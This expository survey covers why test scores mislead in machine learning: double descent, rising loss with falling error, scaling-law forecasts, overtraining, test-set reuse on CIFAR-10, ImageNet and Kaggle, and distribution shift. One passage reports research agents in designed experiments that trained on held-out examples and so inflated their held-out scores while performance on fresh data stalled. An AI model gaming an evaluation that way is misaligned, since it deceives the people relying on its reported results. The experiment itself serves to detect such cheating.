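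The number of examples used in each training step can also affect test performance. *Understanding the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Adam in Learning Neural Networks* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a two-layer network trained on a simple model of image data with Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent. The network ends up with high test error if each step uses a large batch of examples, and with almost none if the batches are small. Large batches let the network fit the noise in the images. Two standard networks showed the same pattern on CIFAR-10.

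### Early stopping

Developers usually stop training when the validation score no longer improves, which helps some networks more than others. In Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet runs with true labels and no regularization, test accuracy peaked at 63.2% and ended at 59.8%. With weight decay as the only regularizer, it peaked at 72.6% and ended at 67.2%. They saw no benefit from stopping early on CIFAR-10. They call the ImageNet gains "potential" because they used the test set itself to pick the best stopping point.

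The usual explanation for early stopping is that test error follows a U-shaped curve. As training goes on, or as models get larger, test error first falls because the model learns real patterns, then rises because it starts to fit chance patterns in the training sample. For some models, test error falls again with further training or greater size.

### Double descent

In *Reconciling modern machine-learning practice and the classical bias–variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019) trained a series of models on 10,000 MNIST digits. Each model computed N fixed random features of an image and learned only how to weight them. As N increased, test error followed a pattern called *double descent*: it fell, rose, and fell again. At N = 10,000, where the model could first fit every training example, it had no predictive ability. With still more features, test error dropped below its earlier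 minimum, although training error was already zero.

A case with one training example, whose label is off by 0.1, shows why the peak occurs. If the model has a single feature, with a value of 0.05 on that example, the weight has to be off by 2 to fit the label. The prediction on a new example where the feature is 1 is then off by 2. If the model instead has 100 features, each equal to 1 or −1, changing each weight by 0.001 is enough to fit the bad label. On a new example with random signs, these changes mostly cancel, leaving an error of about 0.01. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise attributes double descent mainly to variance, meaning how much the predictions depend on the particular training sample, and adds that it does not imply that larger models always generalize better.

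Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found the same curve in deep networks. They gave 15% of the CIFAR-10 training images a wrong label and trained ResNet18, a standard image network, at different widths for up to 4,000 *epochs*, or passes over the training set. Test error peaked at the width where training error first came close to zero. In wide networks, test error also fell during training, rose as the network came close to fitting the training set, and fell again. In some runs the final error was lower than the first minimum, so stopping at the first rise would have produced a worse model. Networks of medium width followed the classical U-shaped curve and benefited from early stopping, while the smallest networks kept improving.

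Extra training data can worsen test performance near the peak, because a model that could just fit the smaller dataset may perform worst when trained on the larger one. For some sizes of translation model, Nakkiran and colleagues got worse test results with 18,000 sentence pairs than with 4,000.

"Deep Double Descent" proposes as a general rule that test error peaks when the number of training examples is about equal to the largest number the training procedure can fit. The rule is hard to refute because the paper gives no way to predict how wide the region around the peak is.

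Wrong labels make the peak much larger. Without added label errors, Nakkiran and colleagues saw a plateau instead of a peak on CIFAR-10 as ResNet18 got wider, but they still saw a peak on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) found a strong second fall in ResNet18's test error during training only when more than about 2.5% of the labels were wrong. In *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023), a two-layer network trained on 4,000 correctly labeled digits improved steadily as it got wider. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), theorists can derive the curve rigorously for linear, random-feature and kernel models, but nonlinear deep networks are more complex.

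Training error is a poor guide to test error on both sides of the peak in test error. Just before the peak, test error rises while training error falls, and after it, test error falls while training error stays at zero. A validation set shows both changes if training continues long enough, or the models get large enough, for test error to fall again.

### Test loss that rises while test error falls

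The surrogate loss and the target measure can also move in opposite directions on the same held-out images. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017), Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues recorded both while training a network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs.

| Epoch | Training log loss | Training error | Validation log loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
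| 100 | 0.03 | 1.2% | 0.55 | 10.4% |
| 200 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

Validation loss more than doubled while validation error fell by over a quarter. Someone who stopped training at the lowest validation loss in the table would have kept the network with the highest validation error.

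This happens because a few confident mistakes can dominate log loss. Suppose someone scores a spam filter on ten emails at two points in training.

| | Emails right | Probability given to the right label | Emails wrong | Probability given to the right label | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 8 | 0.80 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Later | 9 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.70 |

The later filter makes half as many errors, but its single mistake contributes 0.69 of its 0.70 loss. The same thing happened in the CIFAR-10 run. If all the validation loss came from misclassified images, their average loss rose from 0.52/0.124 = 4.2 at epoch 50 to 1.18/0.089 = 13.3 at epoch 4,000. A loss of 4.2 corresponds to a probability of 1.5% for the right class, and a loss of 13.3 to about two in a million.

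Once a linear filter classifies every training example correctly, its confidence keeps growing because training can still lower the log loss by increasing the weights. Doubling all the weights changes none of the filter's decisions, but it raises a training score of 3 to 6 and cuts the loss on that example from 0.049 to 0.002. The same doubling moves a misclassified validation email from a score of −3 to −6 and raises its loss from 3.0 to 6.0.

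Soudry and colleagues prove this for linear models that can separate the training data. After t steps of gradient descent, the size of the weights is roughly proportional to log t, and the training loss shrinks like 1/t. The direction of the weights approaches the one that leaves the widest gap between the two classes, but the difference shrinks only like 1/log t. This slow convergence may explain why error can keep falling long after the training loss is tiny. If the limiting classifier gets even one validation example wrong, the validation loss grows at least like log t. The theorem is only a plausible explanation for the CIFAR-10 network, because the proof covers only special cases of deep networks and Adam can lead to a different direction.

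Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100. Late in training, its test error fell from 29% to 27% while its test log loss rose. Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, separated the test images that a 50-layer network classified correctly from those it misclassified. Log loss kept falling on the correctly classified images, so the misclassified ones caused the whole rise in test log loss.

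These results are consistent with the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues, which guarantees a low excess error when the excess loss is low but allows a low error even when the loss is high.

Soudry and colleagues advise developers to decide when to stop training by validation error instead of validation loss. This is right when the goal is a low error rate. But a filter that should block a message only when it is at least 91% likely to be spam needs accurate probabilities, so a rising validation loss is a sign of real harm. Mukhoti and colleagues found no stopping point that was best for both error rate and probabilities. Choosing the version with the most accurate probabilities on the validation set meant accepting a much higher test error.

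Developers can often correct the probabilities after training. Guo and colleagues recommend *temperature scaling*, which divides all the network's scores by one number chosen on validation data and leaves its decisions unchanged. In the spam example, dividing the later filter's scores by 3 lowers its log loss from 0.70 to 0.42, and it still makes only one mistake. Mukhoti and colleagues instead change the training loss. Their *focal loss* multiplies log loss by a power of (1 − p), where p is the probability of the right class, so examples the network already classifies confidently have little influence. With this loss, test log loss stayed low throughout training.

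### When loss and error rank models differently

Developers also use held-out scores to choose between finished models. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) proves that zero-one loss is the only loss that ranks models in the same order as their number of errors on every dataset, apart from versions of it that are rescaled or have a constant added for each label.

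They then looked for disagreements between accuracy and log loss in trained CIFAR-10 networks. They compared a reference network with eight others on worst-case performance, searching for the most damaging changes an attacker could make to the test images within a fixed budget. One of the eight had higher worst-case accuracy than the reference network but also higher worst-case log loss, under all three ways of measuring the budget.

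Le and colleagues also found unaltered images on which the network with the lower loss was wrong and the other was right. This can easily happen with ten classes. A network that gives the right class a probability of 0.20 and every other class about 0.09 is correct with a loss of 1.61, while one that gives the right class 0.45 and a wrong class 0.50 is wrong with a loss of 0.80. Le and colleagues selected these images to show the disagreement, so they are not evidence of how often it occurs. The worst-case comparison also doesn't show how often loss and error would disagree about ordinary test scores.

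### Next-token loss and later tasks

The gap between surrogate and target is wider for language models. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, and the pretraining loss is its average log loss on those tokens. Developers want the model to perform *downstream* tasks, such as answering questions or writing programs. Pretraining loss falls predictably as models and datasets grow, so developers would like to use it to forecast a large model's performance on these tasks before paying to train it.

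In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed existing data to see how often task performance, after a suitable transformation, follows a straight line, as earlier researchers had reported. They found a close fit in only 39% of cases, and apparently harmless changes in the experimental setup could change the trend completely. As models grow, performance on some tasks stays flat and then jumps, and on others it gets worse.

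Part of the irregularity comes from how people score the tasks. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right, and that the model gets each token right or wrong independently of the others.

| Probability of each right token | Log loss per token | Chance of a fully right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 60% |

The loss changes less and less while the task score rises steeply. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), an overview of this research, choosing the metric carefully removes some but not all of the irregularity.

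Other studies find stable relationships. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) reports that the loss on one dataset predicts the loss on another through a power law, whose shape depends mainly on the pretraining data. *Small-Scale Experiments* describes a stronger result from 2025, in which models pretrained on the same data to the same loss had the same capabilities, even if they differed in size, architecture or tokenizer (the rule for cutting text into tokens).

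These findings are compatible with the 39%. Performance on a task can be consistently related to pretraining loss without following a straight line. Two models with equal loss will then perform alike, but a forecaster who has seen only small models may still extrapolate wrongly. A relationship between two losses is also easier to predict than one between a loss and a count of right answers. The condition about the data matters because pretraining loss is an average over all kinds of text. A model trained on more program code and one trained on more news can reach the same average but differ greatly at programming.

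*How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) trained models of up to 204 million parameters on chemical data instead of ordinary text. Pretraining loss fell steadily with more parameters and more data, but in some settings it did not predict how well the models did on later tasks.

### When longer pretraining does harm

After pretraining, developers usually *fine-tune* a model by training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as instructions with good responses. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) found that longer pretraining sometimes makes the fine-tuned model worse, an effect it calls *catastrophic overtraining*. The effect occurred in several models of different sizes and architectures. It differs from ordinary overfitting because the model may still be improving at predicting new text when the harm begins.

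The proposed explanation is that a model becomes more sensitive to changes in its weights as pretraining goes on. Near a minimum, moving the weights a distance d raises the loss by about ½hd², where h is the curvature, or *sharpness*, of the loss in that direction. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.50 and a sharpness of 2, and longer pretraining brings these to 2.45 and 6. If fine-tuning moves the weights by 0.2, the loss on ordinary text becomes 2.54 for the first version and 2.57 for the second. The longer-trained version started ahead but lost more of what it had learned. (These figures are invented.)

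*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) traces the increase in sharpness to the standard practice of gradually reducing the learning rate, or step size, during pretraining. If that is correct, the number of training tokens is only part of the cause, and a different learning-rate schedule might reduce the harm. The 2025 study had left open the role of the optimizer and the pretraining data. That study's theoretical analysis suggests that the problem is worst when fine-tuning teaches something very different from pretraining, and may then be unavoidable even with regularization. In its experiments, regularization helped only sometimes.

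A developer therefore can't rely on pretraining loss alone to decide when to stop pretraining a model that people will use only after fine-tuning. The developer can instead save several versions during pretraining, fine-tune each one, and compare their results on validation data for the final task. This takes more compute than checking the pretraining loss, but it measures the performance of the model people will use.

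## How much reused test sets have misled in practice

The coin-flip attack shows how misleading a reused test set can be in the worst case. By 2018, researchers had been tuning image classifiers against the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for almost ten years. As a result, much of the reported progress could have been overfitting to those images.

### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

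To find out, researchers at Berkeley and MIT collected new test images by repeating the steps that had produced the old ones. They started with CIFAR-10, whose images came from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures filed under search keywords. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues traced every CIFAR-10 image back to its keyword, such as "stealth bomber" for some airplanes, and drew new images from the same keywords in the same proportions. One author selected images under the original labeling instructions, another rejected unclear ones, and the team removed near-duplicates of CIFAR-10 images. They ran no classifier on the new set of about 2,000 images until it was complete.

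For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues collected pictures from a similar period on Flickr, the photo-sharing site used for the original. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, marked which pictures in grids of 48 showed a given object. The share of workers who mark a picture is its *selection frequency*. For each of the 1,000 classes, Recht and colleagues chose ten pictures whose selection frequencies matched those of the original images.

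Every model lost accuracy, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet.

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points | Drop on the probit scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: best network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10: ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10: random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet: best network | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 0.36 |
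| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 0.31 |

Old and new accuracies lay close to a straight line on both datasets:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

The slopes are the main evidence against overfitting by reuse. The best CIFAR-10 network led ResNet-110 by 4.9 points on the old test images and by 10.3 on the new ones. If later models had improved by tuning to the old images, each point gained on those would have brought less than a point on the new ones, and the slope would have been below 1.

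A slope above 1 is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because harder images alone can produce it. Recht and colleagues illustrate the straight lines with a simple model in which every image has a difficulty, every classifier has a skill, and the chance of a right answer is Φ(skill − difficulty), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the new images are harder on average but vary as much in difficulty as the old ones, then Φ⁻¹(accuracy), which is accuracy on the *probit scale*, falls by the same amount for every classifier. The last column of the table gives this fall, calculated from the published accuracies. It is nearly constant on CIFAR-10. A fall of 0.45 lowers an accuracy of 85.6% by more than 12 points but an accuracy of 98.4% by only 3, because fewer images are borderline for the better classifier.

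The better argument against overfitting on CIFAR-10 is therefore that the fall is no larger for the newest networks, which had the most tuning. On ImageNet, however, the fall grows from 0.31 for AlexNet to 0.36 for the best network. Had the best network fallen by only 0.31, it would have scored about 1.5 points higher on the new images. The larger fall could be due to a little overfitting, or to the new images varying more in difficulty than the old ones.

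Recht and colleagues also point out that if reuse had inflated every model's score by the same amount, the line would be lower but its slope would not change. They still thought harder images were the more likely cause, because the scores varied greatly with how they selected pictures. When they took the ten most frequently selected pictures of each class, accuracy was 2.1 points higher on average than on the original images. It was 3.2 points lower when they chose randomly among pictures that at least 70% of workers had selected, and 11.8 points lower when they matched the selection frequencies of the original images. All three sets had correct labels and came from the same pool.

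### A bias in the new ImageNet images

Matching selection frequencies didn't make the new images about as hard as the old ones, even though selection frequency matters so much. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) explain why in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. With only about ten workers per picture, a measured frequency is a noisy estimate of the true one. They compare the problem to matching fair coins with coins that always land heads. If you flip every coin ten times and keep only the fair coins that land heads every time, their records match those of the rigged coins exactly, but they will land heads only half the time from then on.

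Similarly, most candidate pictures from Flickr were worse than ImageNet's, so a candidate's high measured frequency was often due to luck. Recht and colleagues measured average frequencies of 71% for the old images and 73% for the new. Engstrom and colleagues showed each picture to 40 workers and got 85% for the old and 81% for the new. They also repeated the original matching with five workers per picture instead of ten, and the drop in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14, as we'd expect if noise were the cause.

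They then estimated how well models would have done on new images with the same true selection frequencies as the old ones. Their best estimate reduced the drop from 11.7 points to 3.6, give or take 1.5. Two cruder corrections reduced it to 5.7 and 4.6 points.

This supports the view that the new images were harder, since it accounts for about eight of the twelve points without any overfitting. But it weakens the argument from the slope, which is 1.01 ± 0.09 after the correction. At the low end, 0.92, about two of the 26 points gained between AlexNet and the best network would not have carried over to new images.

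Reuse probably contributed less than the remaining 3.6 points. Engstrom and colleagues point out that the original images had passed checks by two groups of workers, one in the original project and one in the replication, whereas the new images had passed only the replication's checks. Their correction also ignores noise from differences between individual workers.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

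Kaggle randomly splits the test set for a competition into public and private parts, so there is no need to match images. Contestants submit predictions for all the test examples without knowing which are public and which are private. They see only their public scores during the competition, and the private scores decide who wins. Because the split is random, the difference between the two scores is a fairly direct estimate of the adaptivity gap and doesn't include a distribution gap.

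*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In the 34 competitions that used accuracy, the average public score was mostly within two points of the average private score, and was lower about as often as higher. Overfitting would have made the public score higher. The largest competition, on predicting voting outcomes, drew 35,247 submissions and had about 249,000 public test examples. On a two-class test set of that size, someone who used all those submissions for the coin-flip attack could have inflated a score by about 12 points. The competition's actual public and private scores were almost identical.

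Roelofs and colleagues then looked only at the top 10% of submissions by public score, where overfitting should be worst. Among the four largest competitions, the public score was clearly too high in one, by about a point, and too low in another by a similar amount.

The most sensitive test found signs of some overfitting. For each submission, it measured how likely so large a gap between the public and private scores would be if chance alone had divided the submission's mistakes between the two parts. In most of the four competitions, improbably large gaps were more common than chance would explain. They were most common among the top submissions and least common among each team's first submission, as would happen with overfitting. However, with nearly 200,000 test examples, even a gap far too small to matter can be statistically significant.

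Five of the accuracy competitions had much larger gaps:

- In one on recognizing surfaces from robot data, the organizers confirmed that the public and private parts were not random samples of the same data.
- One had about 4,000 brain recordings, but they came from only seven people.
- One had 90 public test examples.
- Two had private test sets of 209 and 100 examples.

Roelofs and colleagues don't count these as overfitting by reuse. That is reasonable for the robot data, but reuse should do the most harm on very small test sets, and a gap on such a set could come from reuse, chance or both. They tentatively suggest using at least 10,000 test examples as protection.

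Kaggle may also show less overfitting than other settings, because contestants know that a private score will decide the winner and so have a reason not to trust small gains on the public score. Researchers who publish results on a public benchmark usually face no second test.

### Tuning on the test set on purpose

Researchers sometimes tune *hyperparameters* (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate) on the same examples they use to report results. The organizers of ImageNet and of GLUE, a set of language tests, withhold the official test labels, so people often use the public validation data for both purposes. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured how much this inflates scores.

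They used eight model designs on each of five datasets, with 30 runs per design. Each run went like this:

1. Divide the data at random into training, validation and test sets.
2. Pick 30 random combinations of hyperparameters and train a model with each.
3. Find the model with the best validation score and the model with the best test score.
4. Subtract the first model's test score from the second's.

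This took 36,000 trained models. The difference in the last step can't be negative, and its average is the inflation from tuning on the test set.

| Dataset | Labeled examples | Average inflation | Designs that overtook a better one when only they were test-tuned | Designs that overtook when all were test-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 2,767 | 1.8 points | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
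| MNIST-1D (simplified digits) | 4,000 | 1.1 points | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| MRPC (are two sentences paraphrases?) | 4,076 | 1.3 points | 5 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 9,594 | 0.6 points | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 | 0.1 points | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

The inflation was largest on the smallest dataset, where one design gained 2.8 points, and nearly zero on the largest. When Fregonara and colleagues ran the chosen CIFAR-10 models on the 2,000 new images from the 2018 replication, those tuned on the test set did no better than those tuned on the validation set.

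When each of the 40 designs in turn was tuned on the test set while its rivals were tuned on validation data, 18 overtook a better design. When all the designs were tuned on the test set, their scores rose by similar amounts, so the ranking hardly changed. The only two swaps were between designs whose scores differed by less than the usual variation between runs. The best design stayed the same on all five datasets.

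Fregonara and colleagues also stress that the inflation was smaller than the run-to-run variation in 35 of the 40 cases. The inflation still matters, because random variation averages out over repeated runs, while the inflation always raises the score. The rankings also held up when each design got 30 tries, but on a real leaderboard one team may try 30 combinations and another 3,000.

Random search is also a mild form of reuse. It chooses combinations without looking at earlier scores, so the simple margin for models fixed in advance applies. For 30 models and 10,000 test examples, that margin is 1.9 points, which already rules out a large error. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that methods that learn from earlier scores could inflate results more.

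### Research agents with short prompts

Bertran and colleagues' AI agents learned from earlier scores for up to several hundred rounds, yet showed no overfitting on any of eight datasets. The researchers suspected that the agents' successful strategies were simple enough to describe in a few words. Fresh agents working from 32-token prompts matched all but three results, and those three were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

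In one case, an agent built a language model with about 30 choices that departed from the defaults. Fresh agents matched its performance when given 16-token prompts that named settings such as the number of layers, the optimizer and the batch size. Eight-token prompts left out the batch size and two other settings, and performance collapsed. With an empty prompt, fresh agents did only as well as the first agent had on its first attempt, so the longer prompts did contain what that agent had learned from its search.

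In the runs designed to produce overfitting, Bertran and colleagues gave agents the held-out examples. For several tasks, they also shrank the held-out set or added wrong labels to make memorizing more rewarding. The agents often trained directly on the held-out examples, and from then on their held-out scores kept rising while their scores on fresh data stalled or fell. The scores of agents that worked from short prompts tracked the fresh-data scores, because a short prompt cannot hold thousands of memorized labels.

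This detects crude cheating well, but such extreme runs are weak evidence about the slow, unintended overfitting that people worry about on public benchmarks. The mathematical guarantee is also loose. With 100,000 possible tokens, there are about 10¹⁶⁰ possible 32-token prompts, so the margin for 5,000 held-out examples is about 20 points. The guarantee covers only the model built from the prompt, not the agent's original model.

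Another weakness is that the prompts are short only for a reader who already knows a lot about machine learning. Part of that knowledge came from years of published scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so a phrase such as "use a wide ResNet" may bring in information from those test sets that the prompt's length doesn't reflect. To rule out memorized held-out examples as well, Bertran and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment on datasets collected after the language model's training ended.

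### Why reuse has done so little harm

The explanations on offer all limit how much information about the test examples can influence the final model.

One possible explanation for so little overfitting is that the models are very alike, which narrows the margin of error. Recht and colleagues found that their CIFAR-10 networks shared many errors. Kaggle contestants also overfitted very little, even though they used a wide range of methods. Similar models could still be part of the reason, since many contestants rely on the same few software libraries.

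A large number of classes also makes a test set harder to exploit, as Feldman and colleagues showed. This may have protected ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, but it can't explain the Kaggle results for tasks with two classes.

Blum and Hardt suggested that researchers in effect run the Ladder by paying attention only to clear gains. The success of the agents with one-bit replies fits this, since it suggests that useful progress doesn't depend on tiny differences. But ignoring small gains isn't always necessary, because Fregonara and colleagues picked the highest test score however small its lead, and the inflation was still modest.

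Compressible strategies seem to be the most general of these explanations. A handful of settings can't encode much about 10,000 labels, whether or not the models resemble each other, so the explanation applies to both the random search and the agents. It also fits the failures, which happened when agents put held-out examples into the training data, which let information reach the models without going through the settings. Nobody has measured how much information human researchers took from CIFAR-10 or ImageNet over ten years, so the evidence that compressibility protected those two benchmarks is indirect.

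### Do rankings carry over when scores don't?

Every model scored lower on the new test sets, but the order of the models barely changed. In the essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt generalizes from this result, arguing that benchmarks contribute to science mainly through rankings rather than scores.

Even in Recht and colleagues' data, the ranking is stable only for models whose accuracies clearly differ, and near-ties at the top can change order. The ImageNet network that had ranked first came third on the new images, and the one that had ranked fourth came first. Their original accuracies were only 0.4 points apart, and both scored 72.2% on the new images.

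A harder test is whether models keep their order on very different data. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built *ImageNot* to be as unlike ImageNet as possible while keeping its size, with 1,000 classes and 1,000 pictures in each. They chose classes that ImageNet doesn't have and took pictures from a huge web crawl, selecting them only by how closely their captions matched the dictionary definition of the class. Nobody checked the labels, so many are wrong. The two datasets look so different that a network could identify which one a picture came from 97% of the time.

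Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine well-known designs from scratch on ImageNot, from AlexNet to recent ones. They set the same tuning budget for every design beforehand, so that they couldn't keep tuning until they got the order they expected. All nine ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet. The gains relative to AlexNet were nearly the same on both datasets, with the best design reaching about 1.5 times AlexNet's accuracy on each.

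The designs kept their advantage on data that share no images or classes with ImageNet, which is strong evidence that the large improvements were real and didn't come only from fitting designs to ImageNet's test images. It's weaker evidence about small improvements, because these nine designs were milestones and most of them differ widely in accuracy. On CIFAR-10, where Salaudeen and Hardt trained each design three times, the error bars of most of the best designs overlapped. They also cite earlier work by Kornblith and colleagues, in which the order did not fully hold on some smaller and older datasets, although accuracy there still correlated strongly with accuracy on ImageNet.

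The experiment also concerns designs retrained on the new data, whereas a developer may take a finished ImageNet model and run it on other pictures. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt recreated ImageNet's classes from web pictures chosen by caption, and finished models did significantly worse on them. A ranking may still help that developer choose a model, but it doesn't show whether the chosen model will be good enough. For example, someone who needs a spam filter that loses at most one legitimate email in a thousand needs to know its actual error rate.

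Hardt doubts that even rankings are dependable for language models. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of web text, and a weaker model can outrank a better one because its training text happened to include more material resembling the test. To correct for this, Hardt proposes fine-tuning every model on the same task examples before comparing them.

Language-model benchmarks also combine many tasks into one ranking, and Hardt writes that adding weak models to popular benchmarks can change the order of the top models. For example, suppose a benchmark ranks models by their average place over three tasks. It starts with only models A and B, and then someone adds two weak models, C and D.

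| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, before | 1st | 1st | 2nd | 1.33 |
| B, before | 2nd | 2nd | 1st | 1.67 |
| A, after | 1st | 1st | 4th | 2.00 |
| B, after | 2nd | 2nd | 1st | 1.67 |
| C | 3rd | 3rd | 2nd | 2.67 |
| D | 4th | 4th | 3rd | 3.67 |

B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed and both newcomers are worse overall. Averaging scores instead of ranks would prevent this reversal, but tasks with widely varying scores would then count for more. Hardt argues that no method of combining the tasks avoids every such problem, and that more diverse tasks make the ranking more sensitive to irrelevant changes.

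## Experiments in which new data differ from the test data

A model can keep its rank among other models on new data and still have a much higher error rate. The size of the change in error rate, and whether a developer can predict it, depend on which part of the data distribution has changed.

### Kinds of shift

One can split P(x, y), the probability of an input x with a label y, in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y given x)

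P(x, y) = P(y) × P(x given y)

The usual names for distribution shifts depend on which factor changes. The definitions below follow *From Approximation to Emergence*.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example from spam filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x) | P(y given x) | More newsletters arrive, but people judge each one as before |
| Label shift | P(y) | P(x given y) | The share of spam doubles, but spam looks the same as before |
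| Concept shift | P(y given x) | Nothing in particular | People start to regard newsletters as spam |
| Subpopulation shift | The mix of groups | The rule linking x and y | More of the users write in Welsh |

A developer needs some reason, beyond the name of the shift, to believe that the quantity in the "same" column hasn't changed. The kinds of shift also overlap. A label shift normally changes P(y given x) too, because an ambiguous message is more likely to be spam when spam makes up a larger share of messages.

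### A screening test for a rarer disease

Suppose a model screens people for a disease. It flags 90% of those who have the disease (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of those who don't (its specificity). Its developers test it on 1,000 people, half of whom have the disease. A clinic then uses it on 1,000 people, 2% of whom have the disease.

| | Test: 50% ill | Clinic: 2% ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged | 450 | 18 |
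| Ill and missed | 50 | 2 |
| Healthy and flagged | 25 | 49 |
| Healthy and cleared | 475 | 931 |
| Precision (share of flagged people who are ill) | 95% | 27% |
| Accuracy | 92.5% | 94.9% |

This is a pure label shift, since ill people look the same in the test and the clinic, and so do healthy people. In both places, a flag multiplies the odds of illness by 0.90/0.05 = 18. The odds rise from 1:1 to 18:1 in the test, but only from 1:49 to 18:49 in the clinic.

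Accuracy goes up because nearly everyone in the clinic is healthy, and the model classifies healthy people more accurately than sick people. A model that labeled everyone healthy would be 98% accurate. The model would seem to have improved if judged by accuracy alone, although almost three out of four of its alarms are now false.

### Reweighting the test set

A developer with labeled test data can sometimes estimate performance elsewhere without collecting new labels. *Importance weighting* weights each test example by how common its kind is in the new data relative to the test data. For a label shift, the weight is the label's frequency in the new data divided by its frequency in the test data. In the screening test, each ill person gets a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 and each healthy person 0.98/0.5 = 1.96. The weighted precision is 450 × 0.04/(450 × 0.04 + 25 × 1.96), or 27%, which is the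 precision the clinic will get.

Under covariate shift, the weight depends on the input: w(x) = P′(x)/P(x), where P′ is the new distribution. This works because

P(x) × P(y given x) × w(x) = P′(x) × P(y given x)

and the right side is the new distribution of pairs, provided that P(y given x) is the same in both.

Suppose a spam filter gets 2% of English emails wrong and 50% of Welsh ones, and 100 of its 10,000 test emails are in Welsh. Its test error is about 2.5%. To estimate its error at an office where 40% of the mail is in Welsh, each Welsh test email gets a weight of 0.40/0.01 = 40 and each English one gets 0.60/0.99, or about 0.61. The estimated error is then 21.2%. This estimate is much less certain than an unweighted one from 10,000 emails, because it depends heavily on the 100 Welsh ones. The effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum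 of their squares, is only about 610.

If the test set had no Welsh emails, there would be nothing to reweight. *From Approximation to Emergence* proves that no method can overcome this problem without further assumptions. Suppose two possible worlds have the same English emails with the same labels, but each Welsh email has opposite labels in the two worlds. Data without Welsh emails look identical in both worlds, so any learning method produces the same filter in both. That filter must misclassify at least half of the Welsh emails in one of the worlds.

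Reweighting also fails when P(y given x) changes. Suppose people start to consider a newsletter they used to want to be spam, while the mail itself stays the same. Every weight is then 1, so the estimate stays at the old error rate no matter how many newsletters the filter now gets wrong.

### A change in customers or a fault in the data

P(y given x) can change even when people behave as before. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, give the example of a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will cancel. Some of its features count how much each user has listened recently. These counts can fall because users listen less, or because of a failed *join*, the step that matches listening records to accounts, which leaves some active users with a count of zero. Users who have stopped listening are likely to cancel,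 but users with a false zero are no more likely to cancel than before. The failed join therefore lowers the probability that a user with a recorded zero will cancel.

Leest and colleagues simulated both problems and estimated the model's F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity and has a maximum of 1. The table gives the average error of three estimates.

| What happened | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
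|---|---|---|---|
| Users listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The join failed for half of the users | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Optimal transport pairs each new record with an old one and keeps the old label, which is correct if only the recording has changed. Importance weighting was almost exact when the users had changed. When the join had failed, the weighting did worse than assuming nothing had changed, because it gave extra weight to old users who really had listened to nothing. An engineer who sees only the fall in recorded listening can't tell which estimate to trust.

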